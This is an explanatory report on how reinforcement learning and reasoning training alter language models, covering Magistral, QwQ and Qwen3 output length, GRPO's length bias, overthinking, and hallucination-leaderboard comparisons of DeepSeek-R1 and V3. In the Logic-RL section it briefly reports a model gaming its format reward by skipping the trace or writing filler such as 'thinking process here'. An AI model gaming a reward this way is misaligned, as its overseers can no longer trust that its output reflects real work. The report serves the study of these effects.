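The gains in instruction following and function calling are too small to mean much, but it matters that neither score fell. R1-Zero scored 12 points below its base model on the public version of IFEval. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and the versions of the test differ. Still, Magistral shows that a correctness reward doesn't have to damage instruction following in a model that has already learned it.

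The image scores rose even though the RL problems contained only text. The team observed that the model used its extended thinking on image questions of every type. In a separate experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, RL on mathematics alone raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%. A way of working learned on one kind of problem can spread to others, so training on mathematics and code could affect ordinary conversation too.

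The paper's abstract says that RL on text "maintains most of the initial checkpoint's capabilities". The tests support that, but they don't measure the model's manner. A reply can obey a three-sentence limit and still flatter the user, and a model can call a calculator correctly while agreeing with a false premise. Magistral Medium could have become colder, blunter or more deferential than its parent without scoring lower on any of these tests.

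One published example is relevant to candour. Magistral Medium is given a photograph of a crinkled leaf and a multiple-choice question about the cause. One option is "I don't know and I don't want to guess". In its reasoning trace, the model rejects that option as "not a valid answer as we are tasked to determine the cause". This is consistent with a reward that never favours abstaining, but the team did not publish Medium 3's answer to the question, and the chat model may have rejected the option too.

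A test of candour has to treat abstentions differently from errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Two models that each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy. But if one answers the remaining 60 wrongly, while the other answers 30 wrongly and declines to answer 30, their hallucination rates are 100% and 50%.

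### How the weights moved

Rastogi and colleagues also studied how RL changed the weights, using the RL-only version of the 24-billion-parameter model rather than Magistral Medium. They collected the weights from every checkpoint and found the two directions in which the weights varied most. They then moved the final weights by different amounts along these directions and had each altered model answer each of 512 prompts 16 times.

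The Magistral paper describes a "length" direction in the model's weights. As the weights moved along it, responses grew longer and rewards rose, until the responses reached the length limit. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length raised the reward by about the same amount.

This suggests that learning to write longer traces was a large part of what RL did. It gives little evidence about the rest of the model's character, because the method picks out the largest movements and a change of tone might need only a small one. The team also measured only the reward and length of the altered models' responses, and only on training-style problems.

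### Mistral's own complaint about conversation

Mistral's later paper *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models in which the chat and reasoning versions were trained separately from the same base model, rather than the reasoning version being trained from the chat version. It reports that reasoning models "often lag in general conversational quality" and that Mistral's did too.

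The lag appeared even though their RL had a second stage for general requests, in which a language model checked each response against a list of criteria. The team added preference training at the end to fix it. The model generated two responses to each request, and a reward model ranked them without their reasoning traces. Scores on chat benchmarks rose substantially for the two larger models. The smallest showed no significant gain on public tests but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations.

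The chat siblings had already received this kind of preference training. The reasoning models may therefore have lagged because they had not yet had it, rather than because reasoning training had harmed them. Magistral Medium's parent, however, was a finished chat model, so comparing conversational quality before and after RL would have shown whether training on the reward had harmed it.

Liu and colleagues also found that SFT can make a chat model ruminate in its answers without any correctness reward. When they added long reasoning traces to the chat model's SFT data, its science and mathematics scores improved, but its answers filled with internal monologue and backtracking. In their example, the model interrupts its answer to a problem about number bases with "Wait, but let's check another way." The team judged this unnatural for a general-purpose chat model.

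### Later versions and the end of separate flagships

In July 2025, Mistral AI released *Magistral Small 1.1*, promising about the same performance as version 1.0, with a better tone, shorter answers to easy prompts and fewer endless loops. The AIME 2024 score barely changed, from 70.7% to 70.5%. Tone can evidently change while mathematical skill stays the same, but Mistral doesn't explain how it changed the tone. It revised the system prompt at the same time, replacing the request for a concise summary with one for a self-contained response.

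The two download pages show answers to the same request, for four sentences that each have one word fewer than the last. Version 1.0 puts its sentences in a mathematical box, although its recommended system prompt forbids boxes. The format reward had required boxes for mathematics, and the habit seems to have spread to this non-mathematical request. Version 1.1 gives a polite introduction and a plain numbered list. These are single samples from a model that also had SFT, so they can only hint at what RL does.

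Version 1.2, from September 2025, started from a newer parent model, Mistral Small 3.2, and scored 86.1% on AIME 2024. Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2* again lists a better tone and fewer endless loops as improvements. Willison (2025) quotes the company's announcement, which described the responses as clearer and more natural. These improvements may not extend to candour. In one of Mistral's own samples, the user asks where a photograph of an Eiffel Tower replica was taken. The model considers "Shenzhen or another major city" in its trace, then gives Shenzhen as the most probable location in its answer. The image's file name identifies the place as Tianducheng, which is in Hangzhou.

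Mistral has since merged its main chat and reasoning lines. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (March 2026) announced a hybrid model. The company says that the model's chat style is equivalent to Mistral Small 3.2's when reasoning is off, and that it is as verbose as earlier Magistral models at high effort. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes a larger hybrid that replaced both Medium 3.1 and Magistral in Le Chat, the company's chatbot. The smaller Ministral 3 family still has separate reasoning models.

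Mistral AI's *Magistral Medium 1.2* (2025) lists 22 May 2026 as that model's deprecation date. Mistral released the weights of Magistral Small but not Magistral Medium, so outsiders can still download and study only Magistral Small, which was trained partly by imitation.

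## Qwen2.5-Instruct, QwQ and Qwen3: length of reasoning and of answers

Mistral's researchers traced how RL had changed a model's weights and found that the clearest effect was on output length. Alibaba's Qwen models allow a closer look at this effect, because the Qwen team built both a chat model and a reasoning model from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and later a family of hybrid models.

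A reasoning model can be verbose in its trace, its final answer, or both. The reward for correct answers explains a good deal about the length of traces but much less about the length of final answers, which in most of the measured pairs are about as long as those a model gives without much reasoning.

### How Qwen trained QwQ-32B

The download page for Qwen's reasoning model, *QwQ-32B*, lists Qwen2.5-32B as the model's base and SFT and RL as parts of its post-training. QwQ-32B therefore has the same base as the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Alibaba (2025) announced it on 6 March 2025 as a compact rival to much larger reasoning models.

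Training began with a cold start, but Qwen does not describe the examples used. The first stage of RL covered only mathematics and programming, with rewards from automatic checks. A second, shorter stage covered general skills, with rewards from a general reward model and some rule-based checks. Qwen reports that the second stage improved instruction following, alignment with human preferences and agent performance, with no significant loss in mathematics or programming.

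QwQ therefore learned from both preference and correctness rewards, as R1 did. Unlike DeepSeek, Qwen published no scores from between training stages, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced a given habit in QwQ.

Qwen had already released an experimental version, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. A Qwen developer, hzhwcmhf, in *Update README.md*, an edit to that model's page, listed four faults:

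- It may switch languages unexpectedly.
- It may reason in circles, producing a long response with no conclusion.
- It needs stronger safety measures.
- It is weaker at common sense and nuanced language than at mathematics and programming.

The first two faults were still partly present in the final release. Qwen advises users to run QwQ-32B at a temperature of 0.6, because always choosing the most likely token can make it repeat itself endlessly. A penalty on repeated words also helps, but a high setting may make the model mix languages. DeepSeek and Mistral also encountered language mixing, and Mistral had to reduce endless loops in Magistral Small, so these faults probably come from reasoning training in general rather than from something specific to Qwen's data.

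### Tokens in the whole response

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, counted the tokens that models wrote in response to mathematics problems, adding trace and answer together. They used 582 grade-school word problems from a set called GSM8K and 58 competition problems from a set called MATH. The models they tested included these three, all built on Qwen2.5-32B:

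| Model | Post-training | Tokens, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat training | 246 | 1,114 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on DeepSeek's R1 examples | 519 | 3,246 |
| QwQ-32B | Cold start and two stages of RL | 1,896 | 5,037 |

The paper lists the same two figures for QwQ and another model, S1.1-32B, so one row may be a copying mistake. But the paper's text also gives QwQ's length on GSM8K as about 1,800 tokens, which supports the first figure.

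Taken at face value, the numbers show that QwQ wrote nearly eight times as much as its chat-trained counterpart on the easy problems, where the chat model already did best, and about four and a half times as much on the hard ones. Fan and colleagues found no correspondingly large gain in accuracy on GSM8K from the extra text.

The distilled model had no RL of its own. On MATH it still wrote about as much as its teacher R1, which averaged 3,200 tokens, but on GSM8K it wrote less than half of R1's 1,226. Imitation alone can evidently pass on long reasoning without passing on all of the excess length on easy questions.

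### Words in the final answer

Those counts don't show how much of the text was for the user. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives a better idea, because it records the average length of models' summaries. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, asked each model for a concise summary of each of 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and measured the results on the 831 that every model was willing to summarise. These figures are from August 2025:

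| Models compared | Words with no trace or less reasoning | Words with a trace or more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 88.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 67.9 | 201.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 83.6 | 96.4 |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 81.6 | 79.2 |

R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, which is consistent with DeepSeek's instructions to keep the cold-start answers concise. Answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed in length, and GPT-5 wrote about 15% more at high effort.

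QwQ-32B-Preview is the exception, with output three times as long as that of its chat-trained counterpart. Vectara ran it from the downloaded weights and doesn't say whether it removed the reasoning before counting words. If some reasoning was left in, the 201.5 words include both reasoning and answer. The finished QwQ-32B isn't on the list.

Final answers can also get longer without as large a change in method as the one from V3 to R1. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, averaged 138.9 words, nearly twice the original's 77.1. Both models reason before they answer, so the presence of a reasoning trace can't explain the difference. All these results come from one kind of task, in which the prompt asks for concision and the model has little to work out. The results might be different for explanations and advice.

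### Why RL lengthens traces

The most obvious reason is that models solve more problems when they reason for longer. A response that includes a second approach or a corrected mistake is more likely to end in the right answer. GRPO then makes every token in that response more probable, including the "wait" that led to the correction.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They rewarded correct solutions in the required format. Over the first 1,000 steps, the model's average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Its accuracy eventually rose from 19% to 89%.

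Xie and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Base with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Under the same RL, the two models' accuracy and reward followed nearly identical curves. Responses grew longer in both, somewhat faster in the base model, and the Instruct model ended up slightly more accurate. So earlier chat training did little to prevent RL from lengthening the model's reasoning, which agrees with Mistral's experience of training a finished chat model. Xie and colleagues tested only puzzles and mathematics, though, so their results don't show whether the Instruct model also became wordier in conversation.

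The model also produced some of its reasoning because the format reward required it. Under the team's early, looser rules, the model sometimes skipped the trace and answered directly, or filled the space with phrases like "thinking process here". The team tightened the rules until these tricks no longer earned the reward.

Response length and accuracy don't always rise together. In another pair of runs, one model became more accurate while its responses got slightly shorter, and the other's responses kept getting longer with no gain in accuracy. The runs differed in both settings and puzzle difficulty, so the cause of the different results is unclear, but the first run shows that a model can improve without writing longer responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared RL techniques on Qwen3 models in *Part I* and found that harder training problems often led to longer responses.

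A correctness reward can also eliminate the reasoning trace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO training on questions about audio shrank responses to almost nothing because the model learned to answer without reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning steps as well, with no length penalty, made responses grow without limit. Whether RL makes a model long-winded therefore depends on the task and on what the reward covers besides correctness.

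### Dividing by response length

A detail of GRPO may also lengthen responses for no useful reason. In its usual form, the algorithm adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a response and divides by the number of tokens. The push on each token of response i is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where A is the response's advantage and |o| is its length in tokens.

When one response in a group of four is correct, each wrong response has an advantage of about −0.58, which comes to −0.0058 per token in a response of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000. The correct response's advantage of +1.73 comes to +0.0173 per token at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000. Per token, training therefore reinforces short correct responses more than long ones and discourages long wrong responses less than short ones.

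Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025) and argued that it might partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper thinking. They also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with each algorithm. Responses grew under both as the reward rose, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. But under ordinary GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward began to level off, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test problems were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the experiment doesn't prove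 that the division by length caused these differences.

Liu and colleagues also sampled from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any post-training and found that some responses already contained self-reflection, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." RL made such remarks more common in R1-Zero, but responses that contained them weren't reliably more accurate.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) replied within weeks in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, objecting that a longer response has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. At 1,000 tokens, each token's penalty is a tenth of what it is at 100, but there are ten times as many tokens, so the total is still −0.58. They agree that wrong answers push length up and right ones push it down, but they give a different reason. Every complete response ends with a special stop token. When a response has a negative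 advantage, training makes that token less probable at that point, so the model is more likely to continue next time.

This account explains why responses still grew under Dr. GRPO, but it is incomplete. A negative advantage also makes every other token in the response less probable, including those that prolonged it. The account identifies a pressure towards length but does not show that it outweighs this opposing effect.

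Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a small distilled model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. Its responses still became longer as the PPO loss fell. The result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which gives every response an advantage of zero when all of them fail.

Later studies disagree about how much the division matters:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained on right responses alone, as both explanations predict.
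- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses were considerably longer than right ones when a small Qwen3 base model learned with GRPO's averaging.
- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance, so the bias has little effect on training. It matters more in GSPO, a later algorithm from the Qwen team.
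- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO gave shorter responses than DAPO, an algorithm that weights all tokens equally. DAPO's longer responses weren't reliably more accurate.

The last result seems to be the opposite of what Liu and colleagues would expect. It could still fit their account if most responses in those runs were correct, because GRPO's averaging then favors shorter responses. Dividing by response length probably does make wrong answers longer, but its effect on average length depends on how often the model succeeds. Qwen's description of QwQ doesn't name the RL algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether this division contributed to the length of QwQ's output.

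### One set of weights, two modes

Qwen3, released in April 2025, is a family of hybrid models. A setting turns the reasoning trace on or off. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tested Qwen3-32B both ways on a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones:

| Qwen3-32B | Easy: accuracy | Easy: tokens in the trace | Hard: accuracy | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace off | 96.3% | 0 | 14.9% | 1,423 |
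| Trace on | 97.9% | 1,415 | 51.0% | 12,652 |

On easy questions, about 1,400 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. On hard questions, the model wrote nine times as much with the reasoning trace on as with it off, and got more than three times as many right. The overall benchmark score, which penalizes reasoning on easy questions, was almost the same in both modes, at 25.8 with the trace off and 25.4 with it on.

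Both modes use the same weights, so the 36-point gain must come from writing the reasoning trace. QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are the better pair for studying how reasoning training affects the weights, even though their training differs in more ways.

Replies can still be long with the reasoning trace turned off. On the hard questions, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,423 tokens without a trace, all of them in the visible answer. Mistral Small 3.2, a chat model, wrote 4,307 and got only 9.1% right. Such answers may be longer than R1's final answers, because a chat model does all its working in the visible answer.

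The limit on response length can distort these comparisons. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) turned on Qwen3's thinking without raising the maximum number of tokens, and performance often fell on three of six tests. The largest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. Scores fell mainly because the models ran out of tokens inside the trace and never reached an answer, so the drop on IFEval is not good evidence that thinking made Qwen3 less obedient.

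In July 2025 Qwen dropped the hybrid design and released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both labelled 2507, saying that separate training would give better quality. A month later DeepSeek did the opposite and released a hybrid model, DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek's API had offered V3 as "deepseek-chat" and R1 as "deepseek-reasoner", and V3.1 took over both names. A study that compares the two names after August 2025 is therefore comparing two modes of one model, while an earlier study would have compared two models trained from the same base.

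In both designs, outputs are much longer with reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gave models arithmetic and other number problems and counted the tokens they generated. On addition, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 13 tokens without reasoning and 5,515 with it. The separate Qwen3 models averaged 22 and 3,899. Each reasoning version used nearly 1,000 tokens even to find the smallest or largest number in a list. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, also set to reason as much as possible, used 708 for addition and 105 for the list task, so reasoning training does not always produce such long traces.

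### Overthinking and shorter traces

Researchers noticed early on that reasoning models reason for too long on simple questions, which they call overthinking. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) measured this in QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 by calculating what share of a response's tokens helped to reach the first correct answer. The models typically used the rest to solve the same problem again. On the easiest competition problems, the share was below 50% for both models. Chat models, which stopped after one solution, wasted far less.

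Responses that reach a wrong answer are longer still. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged 3,204 tokens on competition problems it solved and 10,436 on those it failed. Chat models also wrote more when they were wrong, though their responses were much shorter overall. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that concise reasoning is more accurate, but hard problems produce both longer responses and more mistakes, so the averages can't show that length causes the mistakes. Their second experiment supports the claim better. A further round of RL on a few problems that the model could sometimes solve made its reasoning much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

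Other teams subtract from the reward for each extra token. With such a penalty, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) cut a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to GSM8K from 1,629 tokens to 218. Even with the trace included, that is shorter than the 246 tokens that Fan and colleagues recorded for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on similar problems. Accuracy rose slightly on the AIME but fell on the easy sets, where the trace had seemed most wasteful.

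*Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that penalties based on token counts treat all length alike, so they also penalize the reasoning that a hard problem needs. Its method divides the reasoning trace into segments and looks for the point where the model drifts away from an answer it has already reached.

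## Summarising a document: DeepSeek-R1 against V3

Vectara's leaderboard mainly counts faithfulness hallucinations, which are statements in a model's summary that the supplied document does not support. It also records the length of the summaries. On the original test, the hallucination rate was 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3.

Most of R1's extra hallucinations seem to have been true background that the document left out. The gap disappeared when DeepSeek updated both models in spring 2025.

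### How the test works

Every model goes through the same steps:

1. Vectara gives the model a passage to summarise, with an instruction to use only what the text provides.
2. A classifier called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) compares the summary with the passage and produces a score from 0, for no support, to 1, for full support.
3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below that line.

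The rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a summary with five invented details counts the same as one that fails because of a single unsupported adjective.

The passages have a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter have 42 words or fewer (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). A model can hardly shorten a two-sentence passage, so it may be more likely to reword it and fill in the context.

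Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations.

The company checked its result with a method from Google's FACTS project, which uses large language models as judges and averages their verdicts. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives these hallucination rates:

| Judge | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% |
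| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% |

R1 did worse than V3 under every judge, but the size of the gap varied. R1's hallucination rate was nearly four times V3's under HHEM and about one and a half times V3's under the FACTS language-model judges. In 1,000 summaries, that is a difference of about a hundred under HHEM and a dozen or so under the FACTS judges. Chance alone could account for a good part of the smaller difference.

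The typical R1 summary was fine even by HHEM's standard. R1's median score was 0.91 and V3's was 0.93, so the difference comes from a minority of summaries that scored much lower. V3's scores had a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so no more than about 2% of them could fall below 0.5, but Vectara reports 3.9%. It may have used a different cutoff or a different sample for the two calculations.

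### Was the reasoning to blame?

In a follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara tried giving V3 reasoning to work with. In one version, it put the trace R1 had written for each passage in V3's prompt and told V3 to write the summary from that trace. In another, it added "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
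| V3 with R1's reasoning trace | 3.3% |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

Both changes lowered V3's hallucination rate, and Vectara concluded that reasoning probably wasn't the main cause of R1's hallucinations. That is a fair conclusion about R1's traces, because if they were full of misleading material, V3 should have picked some of it up.

The experiment doesn't rule out reasoning *training* as a cause, though. V3 wrote its summaries with its own weights and chat-trained habits, whatever text was in the prompt. R1's post-training could have changed how it turns a good trace into an answer. Having R1 summarise the passages with an empty trace would test this more directly, but Vectara didn't report such a test.

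### A true statement that counts as a hallucination

One passage reads, in full, "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1's summary called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean television show and named the two hosts.

The show is South Korean, and a reader could guess that from the hosts' names. But the passage doesn't mention the country (or, strictly, television), so the summary contains a faithfulness hallucination. It adds as much to the hallucination rate as a summary that gets the hosts wrong.

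Researchers call such an addition benign because general knowledge supports it, even though the document doesn't. Vectara gives three more examples. R1 called the film *Rio* "animated", added the name COVID-19 when summarising case counts that didn't name the disease, and wrote "cannabis" where a report of a police raid mentioned only plants in a grow house.

The cannabis example shows why a company might want the strict rule. R1 guessed correctly, but nothing in the passage identified the plants. The same sentence mentioned a man's arrest, so a wrong guess could do real harm.

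To find out how common benign additions were, Vectara randomly picked 50 passages where HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then checked both summaries of each passage.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

About 72% of R1's 46 hallucinated summaries were benign, compared with 37% of V3's 19. These totals are a poor guide to the models in general, because HHEM flagged R1 so much more often that most of the 50 passages must have been ones where R1 had failed. Vectara concedes that this choice of passages may also have inflated the benign share. Still, the two models made almost the same number of serious mistakes, since benign cases account for 26 of R1's 27 additional hallucinated summaries.

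These shares also help to reconcile HHEM's results with the FACTS judges'. If 28% of R1's hallucinations and 63% of V3's are serious, counting only those lowers R1's rate from 14.3% to about 4% and V3's from 3.9% to about 2.5%. Both are close to the FACTS judges' rates. The calculation is rough because the sample wasn't representative, but it suggests that the language-model judges mostly didn't count benign additions as hallucinations.

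### A mistake or a habit?

The additions are mistakes in this test because the prompt ruled them out, but in an ordinary conversation many users would be glad to learn that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean. Vectara describes R1 as "overhelping", which would mean its high score reflects character more than skill.

That reading is plausible but untested. R1 might instead be slightly worse than V3 at following instructions, as its IF-Eval score also suggests. One test would be to drop the instruction and see whether R1 still adds more background than V3.

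Vectara only guesses that something in R1's training was responsible. Several parts of the recipe could have encouraged the habit:

- The correctness reward gives a model no reason to keep to a document. When it answers a science question, any fact it remembers is fair game.
- DeepSeek trained R1 to consider users' unstated needs in its traces, which may lead it to supply unrequested facts. However, V3 did well when it worked from R1's traces, which counts against this explanation.
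- The prompt behind R1's helpfulness reward asked V3 to look for missing information, so answers with extra background may well have scored higher.

The helpfulness reward seems the most likely of these causes, because it acted on the final answer, where the additions appear. R1-Zero would be a useful comparison, since it was trained without preference rewards or SFT, but Vectara's leaderboard doesn't include it.

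### How far to trust the classifier

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. When it judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language-model judges averaged about 77%.

They also compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 16 of the 45 possible pairs. This was a hard test, because the human labels covered only 75 articles, which the researchers had chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. But a difference of a point or two on the leaderboard still means very little.

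The ten-point gap between R1 and V3 may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because HHEM probably missed quite a few of V3's hallucinations. In Vectara's sample of 50 passages, HHEM's verdicts matched the human annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries, so most of what it flagged there really was unsupported. They matched on only 70% of V3's. HHEM must have passed most of the V3 summaries in that sample, yet the annotators found hallucinations in 19 of them. V3's true rate may therefore be higher than 3.9%.

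The language-model judges had the opposite weakness. A judge with a simple prompt matched the annotators on just 14% of R1's summaries, largely because it didn't flag benign additions. When Vectara prompted the judge to check each summary sentence by sentence, agreement on R1 rose to 78%. Comparing faithfulness scores from different tests therefore requires knowing whether true additions count against a summary.

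### Other pairs and later DeepSeek models

Vectara's leaderboard of August 2025, which still used the original passages, has several other pairs to compare:

| Models compared | No trace or less reasoning | Trace or more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
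| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking, experimental versions | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Only QwQ-32B-Preview has a gap as large as R1's. QwQ's summaries were unusually long, and if they included some of its reasoning, HHEM would have penalised any of it that went beyond the passage. The differences for o1, Gemini and Claude are small, and Vectara found that the FACTS judges rated o1 above GPT-4o. GPT-5 and o4-mini hallucinated less when they reasoned more.

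The second row shows that R1-0528, the May 2025 update, had a rate 46% lower than the original R1's. That agrees with DeepSeek's own announcement, which GDN Online reported as a reduction of about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising. The update also reasoned at greater length than the original, so long reasoning does not require a rate as high as R1's.

Meanwhile, the March 2025 chat model, V3-0324, hallucinated about twice as often as the original V3, and the chat and reasoning models ended up with similar hallucination rates. V3.1, the hybrid that replaced both, had a rate of 5.5%.

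The list included none of Mistral's Magistral reasoning models, but its chat models varied widely. Mistral Small 3 scored 3.1%, Mistral Small 3.1 scored 5.6% and the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium scored 11.4%, so a chat model can evidently come close to R1's rate. Among newer Qwen models, Qwen3-32B scored 2.8% and Qwen3-14B scored 2.2%, both with thinking switched off.

### Longer documents

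In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test because the best models' scores had bunched together at the top. The new one has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult. One, for example, is a manual explaining how the pins on a chip control its start-up. Under the new, stricter prompt, the model may not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and its summary can be at most a fifth of the article's length.

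Rates rose for most models, and well-known reasoning models did poorly. R1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B all scored above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large not far behind.

DeepSeek's newer V3.2 therefore beat R1 comfortably, but the two are not a matched pair, because V3.2 came out most of a year later and is based on the hybrid V3.1. The same problem affects the two Gemini models, which differ in size and generation.

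With longer articles, the score also depends more on the length of the summaries. If 1% of a model's statements are unsupported, independently of one another, a summary with 5 statements has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a summary with 15 has a 14% chance. A model that writes fuller summaries will look less faithful even if each statement is just as reliable. This can't explain the original gap between R1 and V3, because R1's summaries were shorter, but it could account for some of the rankings on the new test.

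### Tests that score faithfulness and facts separately

A model can be poor at keeping to a document and good at recalling facts. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, tested 37 models in Chinese at the University of Hong Kong and scored the two abilities separately. The table gives some of the scores from HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), where higher is better:

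| Models compared | Faithful: chat | Faithful: reasoning | Factual: chat | Factual: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 80 | 68 | 49 | 52 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off and on | 76 | 76 | 51 | 55 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking off and on | 96 | 92 | 64 | 73 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking off and on | 88 | 84 | 57 | 60 |
| Grok 3, thinking off and on | 84 | 76 | 36 | 29 |
| SenseChat V6 Pro and V6 Thinking | 76 | 64 | 41 | 37 |

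R1 was less faithful than V3 but slightly better on facts. The reasoning version scored lower on faithfulness in five of the six pairs and tied in the other. Tencent's Hunyuan models, which are not in the table, are an exception, with the reasoning model T1 scoring 80 and the chat model TurboS 76. HKU Business School says that reasoning models such as Qwen 3 and Claude 4 Opus avoid hallucinations better, but the factual scores support this much more than the faithfulness scores do.

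HKU Business School's test of faithfulness covers more than Vectara's. It includes questions about a supplied passage, but also plain instructions, such as writing an essay in which "trees" appears exactly three times, so R1 may have lost points for miscounting words rather than for adding facts. The differences may also be smaller than they look. Every faithfulness score in the ranking is a multiple of four, which would fit a set of only 25 questions. If so, R1 did worse than V3 on three questions, and several of the other gaps are a single question.

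A much larger test suggests the opposite for DeepSeek. The company kluster.ai, which also sells a hallucination detector, publishes the *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*. In one part, models answer 10,000 questions from short documents, in three sentences at most. R1-0528 went beyond the document in 2.3% of its answers and V3-0324 in 4.7%. R1-0528 still did so less often when the company moved the document to a different part of the prompt. These are the updated models, which were level on Vectara's test. A question with a definite answer also leaves less room for helpful background than a request for a summary does.

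The order was reversed for Mistral's models. Magistral Small went beyond the document in 8.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% for Mistral Small 3, which the Magistral paper names as its parent. The detector may sometimes have judged a model's reasoning along with its final answer. In an example that kluster.ai published from another part of the test, the response being checked opens with several paragraphs of the model's private reasoning. If this also happened with Magistral, some of its hallucinations were in text that users don't normally read.

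## Recalling facts: studies that disagree about reasoning models

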